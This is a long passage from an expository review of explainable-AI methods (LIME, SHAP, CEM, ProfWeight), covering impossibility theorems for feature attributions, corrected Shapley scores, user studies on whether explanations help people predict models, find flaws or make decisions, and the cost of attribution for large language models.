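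The tests don't show that LIME is more faithful than SHAP. The gap of six percentage points on the wine data is three predictions out of 50, and a test based on shifting one feature suits what LIME measures better than what SHAP measures. Spieker and colleagues add that the results depend on the size of the shift, and that some shifted inputs may be unrealistic.

### What to test in CEM and ProfWeight

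CEM doesn't score features, so most of these tests don't apply to it directly. Its search already guarantees that the pertinent positive keeps the class and that the pertinent negative changes it, so checking either would reveal little.

Testing whether the explanation is minimal is more informative. A tester can remove one feature at a time from the pertinent positive, or undo one change at a time in the pertinent negative, and count how many are unnecessary. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they counted unnecessary changes. Features can also be unnecessary only in combination, so a thorough test would remove pairs and larger groups too. The tester should also report how often the search finds no answer, and repeat the search with other reasonable "no signal" values.

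Sufficiency is a natural test for a pertinent positive, which is supposed to be enough by itself. Comprehensiveness tests the stronger claim that the pertinent positive is also necessary, which can be false, as with the applicant who has both a high income and a guarantor. Neither test can check a pertinent negative, because both work by deleting features from the input, and a pertinent negative consists of features the input lacks.

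For ProfWeight, the main test is how often the simple model agrees with the network on new cases. The tester should report this separately for cases that the network gets wrong, where ProfWeight's use of the correct labels matters most. The tester should also compare the result with the same kind of simple model after ordinary training. If the ordinary model agrees with the network just as often, the weights ProfWeight derives from the network have added nothing to the explanation.

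High fidelity still wouldn't show that the two models use the same features. Someone could test this by changing one feature at a time and comparing how the two models' predictions change. In Rudin's reoffending example, changing only a defendant's race could change the surrogate's prediction but not the original's.

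## What can feature scores not reveal about a model?

Even an exact feature score can leave a user's question open. Suppose a model has a single input, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone whose x is 0.75 wants to know whether raising it would raise the output. SHAP can't tell them, because these two models get the same score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output when x is below 0.5 | x | 0.25 |
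| Output when x is 0.5 or more | x | 1.5 − x |
| Output at x = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **SHAP value of x** | **+0.25** | **+0.25** |
| Output at x = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output. The value is +0.25 for both models, but raising x increases the output of model A and decreases that of model B.

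This problem doesn't depend on the jump in Model B's output at 0.5. Replacing the flat part with 3x − 0.5 removes the jump and leaves the average output at 0.5. A score of zero can also mislead. If a model outputs the distance between x and 0.5, its output at x = 0.75 is 0.25, which is also its average output. The SHAP value is therefore zero, yet raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1.

### How general the problem is

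Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every attribution method with two common properties has this problem. The method must be *complete* (also called locally accurate), meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It must also be *linear*, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

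The theorem concerns a user who asks how the output changes as one feature moves within some range around its current value. It has three conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values there.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range the user asks about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it.

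Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition.

The proof builds models like B. Given any behaviour near the input and any attribution, we can keep that behaviour fixed and tilt the line outside that region until the average output produces the chosen attribution. So for every attribution, there is a model with that attribution whose output rises near the input and another whose output falls there.

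Suppose a user has a rule for guessing "rises" or "falls" from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rule's lowest chance of being right about a rising model and its lowest chance of being right about a falling one. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP misleads people half the time. Someone who knows that the model is a weighted sum can usually recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. But SHAP can mislead even for very simple models. In the family ax² − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution contradicts whether the model's output is rising or falling at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines.

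People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measure of survival. A trial either uses a criterion or doesn't, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the same mistake is possible with on/off features. If the two-symptom score were 0 instead of 2 for a patient with both symptoms, SHAP would give fever and cough zero each against a baseline of no symptoms, even though curing either one would raise the score by 5.

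### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, since training might produce better-behaved models than the theorem allows for. They used five tabular data sets and three image data sets, and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction gave the higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

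SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient-based methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence because the test concerned single pixels, while the SHAP software hid whole groups of pixels at a time. The version of LIME was also simpler than the standard one, fitting a weighted sum to 100 small random changes in the numbers without sorting them into bins.

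They recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then testing it on the model. If Bob wants to know whether a higher income would help his application, the bank can enter a higher income and read the new score. This answers his question and is simpler than computing Shapley values.

The bank can test whether a feature matters at all by trying random values of it and checking whether the score changes. This test never flags a feature that has no effect, and each query reduces the chance of missing a real effect, provided there is a limit on how fast the score can change. One feature may need only a few queries. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

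### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to make another criticism of SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which they summarised for a wider audience in *Explainability is Not a Game*. They call a set of features *sufficient* if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. (CEM's pertinent positives meet a weaker condition, because they only have to preserve the prediction when the other features have their "no signal" values.) A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

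Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with only two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input in the last row, fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. Changing the output requires changing x1.

Suppose all four inputs are equally likely. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, and 1.25 when only x2 is known. Adding x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is 0. Adding x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore assigns the whole score to x2, even though changing x2 alone would not change the output here.

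Marques-Silva and Huang describe a similar model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who majors in science, SHAP gives honours status a score of zero and her major a score of −0.5. If the model's predictions change only for arts students outside the honours programme, SHAP ranks honours status as her most important feature, even though her own prediction stays the same.

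This complete reversal, in which every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, never occurs in models with four on/off features and an on/off output. But Marques-Silva and Huang found at least one milder problem from their list in more than 99% of such models. Huang and Marques-Silva also proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in on/off models with any number of features.

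In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show that the same problem occurs in a continuous model, where the relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. This answers the possible objection that these models are artificial because their outputs jump between a few values. They also quote researchers who defend SHAP by its "demonstrated effectiveness" in published discoveries, and respond that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right, but a discovery that later experiments confirmed would be some evidence that SHAP is useful for suggesting hypotheses.

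A better defence is that SHAP doesn't measure logical relevance. In the two-feature model, the average output is 1.25 when x2 is 1 and 0.25 when x2 is 0, so x2 matters to the model overall, though not when x1 is 1. This justifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't help a user who reads the scores as a ranking of what decided this prediction.

### Corrected scores

The critics still want to use Shapley values. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the *characteristic function*, which assigns a value to each set of features before Shapley's formula divides the credit. SHAP uses the model's average output when those features are known. The paper instead proposes a value of 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected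 score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The corrected scores also leave out how far the output would move if a feature changed, and they are never negative. For the patient with a fever and a cough, keeping either symptom unchanged doesn't guarantee a score of 2, but keeping both unchanged does, so each symptom gets a corrected score of 0.5. The doctor would learn that both symptoms matter, but not that curing one would raise the patient's score to 5.

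The corrected scores can also be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores and, for complex models, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it can miss a counterexample outside the sample.

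Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. Low similarity shows only that the two scores measure different things, not which is more useful.

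An easier change is to keep the SHAP software but replace the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction being explained and 0 if it doesn't. On six small decision trees that the critics used as examples, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs. The modified version never did, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid this error on other models.

### Correlated features and retrained models

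Even if everyone agreed on a score, the ranking could change whenever someone retrained the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use the example of a credit model with two correlated features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change which of them SHAP ranks first. They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

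- *Faithful*: it follows the order of the features' importance scores in the model.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The proof starts with two trained models, one that scores income above the debt ratio and one that scores the debt ratio above income. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

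Correlated features make such pairs of models likely. When two features carry nearly the same information, as with duplicated columns, many models fit equally well, and chance in training can decide which feature a model relies on. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the differences in importance. For boosted trees, an idealised formula predicts that if two features have a correlation of 0.9, one will get about 5.3 times as much credit as the other. In simulations, the trees split on one feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the other, depending on tree depth.

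Their remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains at least 25 models, averages the sizes of their SHAP values, and reports a tie when the data don't separate two features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, but it suits Bob less well because only one model rejected him. If another model relies on a different feature, a faithful explanation of that model should be different.

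### Where this leaves LIME, CEM and ProfWeight

| Result | SHAP | LIME | CEM | ProfWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that behave differently can get the same score (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones (Huang and Marques-Silva) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete (Caraker and colleagues) | Covered | Covered, if the user ranks features across the whole model | Only if the user turns its answers into a ranking | Only if the user ranks the simple model's features |

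The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's coefficients needn't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. If LIME fits a line to x itself with a narrow enough kernel, it gives model A a slope of +1 and model B a slope of −1, which answers the user's question. But if it weights the whole range from 0 to 1 equally, it gives model B a slope of +0.625, and the user again concludes that raising x would help.

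LIME can make the same mistake as SHAP in the two-feature example. If removing a feature sets it to 0, LIME with flat weights gives x1 a coefficient of 0.5 and x2 a coefficient of 1. At a squared kernel width of about 0.91, x1 gets exactly zero and x2 gets 0.5. The coefficient of x1 is clearly larger in magnitude only with narrower kernels, where it approaches −0.5 and the coefficient of x2 approaches zero.

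CEM tests changes to the input on the model instead of assigning scores. Suppose an output of at least 0.9 counts as "high". For model A, CEM can find that raising x from 0.75 to 0.9 changes the class. For model B, it finds no such change, because raising x only lowers the output. CEM therefore distinguishes the two models, but it misses that lowering x to 0.6 would make model B's output high, because it doesn't search for reductions. Its result for model A also describes only one altered input, and doesn't show how the output behaves between x = 0.75 and x = 0.9.

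These theorems don't apply to ProfWeight, because it produces a second model instead of scores for the first. But it can produce the same simple model from two different networks, because all it uses from a network is the probes' accuracy and their confidence in the true label of each training example. If two networks match on these, ProfWeight gives the examples the same weights and, with the same training procedure and random seed, produces the same simple model. The networks could still make different predictions for a new patient, and the simple model would not show this difference.

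## Do the explanations help people judge a model?

The theorems above limit what anyone can conclude from a feature score. People might still judge a model better with a list of scores than without one, but only experiments with people can show whether they do. These experiments measure whether people can predict what a model will do, whether they find its flaws, whether they make better decisions with its help, and how confident they feel. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. An analyst may feel more confident without making better decisions, and someone who can predict every output of a model may still not know which outputs are wrong.

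### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In one version of the test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered copy of the case, and predicted the model's output for the copy. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so the students couldn't succeed just by guessing the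 correct label.

LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% before explanations. On film reviews it added only one point, which could easily be chance. None of the other four methods clearly helped on either data set. The evidence is limited because 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data, so each result comes from only a few students. Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so part of LIME's gain may come from seeing the same material twice. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since accuracy rose by at most five points with the other methods under the same conditions.

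One of the film reviews shows how a list of words can fail. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered copy, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so a student who relied on it would have expected no change. LIME estimates the effect of deleting a word such as "human", which is different from the effect of replacing it with "devoid".

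Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, compared LIME with SHAP. They showed LIME explanations to 24 people and SHAP explanations to 22, all with a background in machine learning. Each person studied three explained predictions from a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices, then predicted the model's output for two more homes, both of which the model had misclassified. SHAP users were right 34% of the time and LIME users 42%, but the difference wasn't significant. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped.

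In the strongest recent test, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated both an AI classifier and its explanations instead of using a particular explanation method. This let them set exactly how accurate the explanations were. The classifier sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find. Each explanation was a heatmap that highlighted the stretch with varying accuracy. Two hundred people with university degrees practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more without feedback. They also described the rule they thought the classifier used.

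| Overlap between the heatmap and the true stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With a perfect heatmap, some people did very well and others stayed near chance. At 70% overlap and below, nobody scored above 75%. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. So inaccurate explanations can make people's predictions much worse, but people may still predict badly when the explanation is accurate. This is probably because the heatmap showed people where to look but not what mattered there. Feature scores also leave people to work that out.

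Adding a written narrative to the scores may not close this gap. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with two language models in the role of users. They made correct predictions about altered inputs 58% of the time with SHAP and a narrative, and 53% of the time with SHAP alone, a difference that could be chance. Because the test used language models, it is weak evidence about people.

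### Finding flaws that nobody has pointed out

In LIME's original experiment with wolves and huskies, almost half the students suspected that the model was relying on snow to tell the animals apart before they saw an explanation. A more useful tool would expose faults that its user doesn't already suspect.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore an income model with one of two tools. Five used SHAP on an ensemble of decision trees, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up one curve per feature, which users can read directly. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the overall average, which made the predictions jump at that age.

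| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category split under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 that may not suit today | 10 of 11 |

The only problem in this table that nearly everyone found was the age of the data. The researchers had asked about it directly, and anyone could spot it without a chart. There was no group without a tool, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the tools helped, but they do show that experienced people can look at a chart containing a serious problem and miss it.

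Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants were less likely to do this. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available.

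*NODE-GAM* (2021) summarizes this work and reports that GAM users answered questions more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users. This fits Rudin's argument for using interpretable models in the first place. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two groups examined different models, though the models were almost equally accurate.

Part of the trouble is how the software draws its charts. Jalali and colleagues found that SHAP's plots changed scale from one case to the next, so a feature with a very small contribution could still get a long bar, which participants took for a large effect. Fixed scales would easily solve this. LIME users couldn't see why the same feature appeared with different ranges in two explanations of the same class. The ranges come from the way LIME sorts numbers into bins, so users need to know about the bins to understand them.

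*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment on hidden flaws. The researchers trained some models to rely on a *spurious* signal, one that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is an example. In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others.

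The study compared predictions alone with three kinds of explanation, none of them LIME or SHAP. SmoothGrad highlights important pixels by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
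|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV users clearly rejected the flawed model, and they did so only when warned. "Ineffective" is slightly harsh for the middle column, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the flawed model's median rating by a point. But a rating of 3 means users were undecided, and a hospital needs its engineer to stop the flawed model.

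The researchers' computed comparisons suggest why this is so hard. If none of the images an engineer inspects contains the hospital tag, a flawed model's explanations look much like a sound model's. If an image does contain the tag, several attribution methods highlight it even for models that ignore it, which could lead the engineer to reject a good model. None of the methods reliably revealed a model that depended on a blurred background.

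Adebayo and colleagues used a more direct test to confirm which models were flawed. They added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. It switched over 85% of the time for flawed models and under 10% for sound ones. An engineer can run the same test, but must first suspect that the model relies on the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies, based on a computed score, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals after all. But a calculation may detect a trace of the flaw that a person reading the explanation might not notice.

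### Making better decisions

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job, so Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's fraud score as well, and finally with the score and the six most important features according to an explanation method. All the transactions were ones for which the model's prediction was uncertain, and half were fraudulent.

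In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used 500 transactions per condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Someone who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time, so the researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

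| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 |

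In 2021, explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score, but this gain was not statistically significant. In 2022, seeing the score caused no such loss. No explanation significantly changed the revenue lost, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP than with the score alone. The order may account for some of that delay, since SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the fake ones came last, when they had had time to learn to ignore explanations.

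Three analysts at one company are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and these experts may have already known everything the explanations could tell them. In interviews, they said the explanations did direct their attention to parts of the data. They wanted more context for the highlighted features, such as how those features matched past decisions, and suggested rearranging the screen around the features to save time.

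A study can easily make explanations look more helpful if it doesn't also test people with the model's score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen more accurately with a model's risk estimate and its SHAP explanations than with neither. The risk estimate alone may account for the whole improvement.

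A larger trial supports the doubts from 2022. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on five data sets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They randomly assigned each case to no explanation or to one of eight versions of SHAP, all eight shown in the same display. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy or sped up the slowest decisions.

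They also found that none of the usual computed measures of explanation quality they tested was positively associated with how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use. A bank that picks an explanation method by its score on a deletion test therefore can't tell from that score whether its staff will benefit.

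### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

Explanations affect people's confidence more readily than their decisions. In the 2022 fraud experiment, the analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, although only LIME's increase was statistically significant. When the explanations listed random or irrelevant features, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone. They could evidently tell when the listed features made no sense, but this didn't improve their decisions.

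The 2026 trial found a similar difference between versions of SHAP. With conditional SHAP, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation. With the interventional version, the usual default, they were only 11% greater, which could be due to chance. The figures support a rise in confidence for only some of the eight versions, though Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise as consistent.

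People usually judge an explanation by comparing it with what they already believe. In a trial run by Jalali and colleagues, participants relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of what the explanation showed. The researchers had to rename the features F1 to F5 before they could test the explanations.

This kind of check works when a fault looks absurd, such as relying on a patient's ID number. But a model can be right for reasons that look odd, such as a browser setting that means nothing to an analyst but is common among fraudsters. A sensible-looking reason can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Matching billing and delivery addresses are normally a good sign, but a thief who has taken over a customer's account may have them too.

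Suppose a fraud model is right on 80 of 100 transactions, and its explanations look sensible 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. An analyst who accepts every prediction with a sensible explanation accepts 90 of them, of which 72 are right and 18 are wrong. That is still 80% accuracy, the same as accepting predictions at random, but she now has a reason to feel confident about all 90, including the 18 mistakes. Checking the explanations would help only if they looked odd more often for wrong predictions than for right ones.

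Other research has found similar problems. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. In the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people's greater trust and sense of understanding partly accounted for their over-reliance on the AI system. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies have found both practitioners and the general public misusing and over-trusting interpretability tools. But Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

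People's ratings of an explanation don't reliably show whether it helps them judge a model. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the ratings did not detectably predict whether they would guess the model's next output correctly. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the heatmaps had errors and users needed a warning. The same problem limits *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of the wider literature. Of the 90 studies it selected, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, which show how much people trust a system but not whether they trust it in the right cases.

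### Contrastive explanations and simpler models

Results for contrastive explanations are mixed so far, though one might expect them to do better because they describe a change in the prediction directly. Hase and Bansal tested a "decision boundary" method that shows a series of edits leading to a different prediction. It raised students' accuracy by about 5 points on the income data and lowered it by about 2 on film reviews, but neither change was statistically significant.

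When Jalali and colleagues showed participants counterfactual examples together with explained examples of the model's mistakes, correct predictions rose from 34% to 52% for SHAP and from 42% to 65% for LIME. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for a second time, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the counterfactuals, the explained mistakes and practice. In the 2026 trial, a version of SHAP that used counterfactual cases as its baseline raised the odds of higher confidence by 55% but left accuracy almost unchanged. That version still gave people a list of scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanations that state what would have to change.

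None of these experiments tested CEM or ProfWeight. CEM's developers asked experts and survey participants for their opinions of the explanations, but didn't ask them to predict the model's next output, find a planted fault or make a decision. A pertinent negative gives the user one correct prediction about an altered case, and a test like Hase and Bansal's could show whether people can use it to predict the model's output in other cases.

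The chip-factory engineer who used ProfWeight's tree was trying to improve production, not to judge the original network.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing global surrogates. Participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a language model, less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them do this, but the weights of a simple linear model trained on BERT's predictions helped significantly. Because this surrogate learned to imitate BERT, the result is better evidence for surrogates that imitate a model than for ProfWeight.

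## Do the methods work on large language models?

Most of the experiments so far used models that choose between a few classes. A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, in response to a prompt that may be thousands of tokens long. LIME and Kernel SHAP can still run, but the user first has to turn the written answer into a score, and each query takes much more computation than one to a small classifier. ProfWeight has no obvious counterpart here, since a decision tree can't write coherent prose.

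### Turning an answer into a number

A common solution, which *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also uses, is to measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer from an altered prompt. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 90%, and masking "France" in the question lowers this to 20%. "France" then gets a high score. This method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also measures only one wording of the answer, so the probability still falls if the altered prompt leads to the same answer in different words.

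Another option is to have a separate classifier rate each answer for some property, such as toxicity. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) take this approach in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. A further difficulty, they point out, is that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose a prompt draws a toxic reply 40% of the time. After one toxic reply, an edit with no effect has a 60% chance of seeming to fix the problem. They therefore compare the answers in aggregate, which takes many replies per prompt.

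*llmSHAP* (2025) describes a similar choice for Shapley values. Repeating each query and averaging the results reduces the noise. Reusing the first result for each query is faster and guarantees that the values keep Shapley's properties, but any random variation in that result carries over into the values.

### What exact Shapley values would cost

For n tokens, exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ queries. At ten queries a second, the cost is:

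| Features | Subsets to query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ years |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹² years |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes exact calculation of Shapley values as generally infeasible above 20 features. Sampling random feature orders instead takes about one query per feature for each order. With 100 tokens, 1,000 orders need about 100,000 queries, or just under three hours. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

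Sampling can work well at moderate sizes. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divided the credit for an outcome among 20 actions taken by four simulated agents over five steps. Estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values, where 1 means identical proportions.

A prompt of 5,000 tokens is much harder, because even one random order takes 5,000 queries. Kernel SHAP also needs at least as many altered copies as features, because otherwise its regression has many equally good solutions. Queries are also slow when a model reasons before it answers. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran Kernel SHAP with 512 altered copies on a small language model that answered with a single letter, which took 135 seconds. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, one answer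 typically took 18 to 29 seconds. At that speed, 512 copies would take about two and a half to four hours.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. This moves most of the computation into training, but the explanation also depends on how well the second network has learned.

### Scoring passages instead of words

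The easiest way to reduce the number of queries is to use larger features. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a language model to score the risks in companies' annual reports. The risk section of a report averages 13.5 pages but has only about five headings, so computing exact Shapley values for the headings takes 32 queries. The user learns which part of the report affected the score, but not which sentence.

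The same approach suits systems that retrieve documents before answering, because a few documents have few subsets to test (64 for six documents). *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives each retrieved document a Shapley-style score for each token of the answer.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids rerunning the model on these subsets. It splits the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by its highest score on each point. If source A scores 0.9 on a point and source B scores 0.6, together they are worth 0.9, of which A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3. This may be a fair way to pay publishers, but it doesn't measure what influenced the answer, because a source that had no effect on the answer still gets credit if it supports what the model wrote.

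### Words that work together

Meaning in language depends heavily on how words combine. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose the sentence scores 4, drops to −3 if either word is masked, and scores 2 with both masked. If only these two words can be masked, SHAP gives each of them +1. Interaction values are more informative, giving −5 to each word and +12 to the pair.

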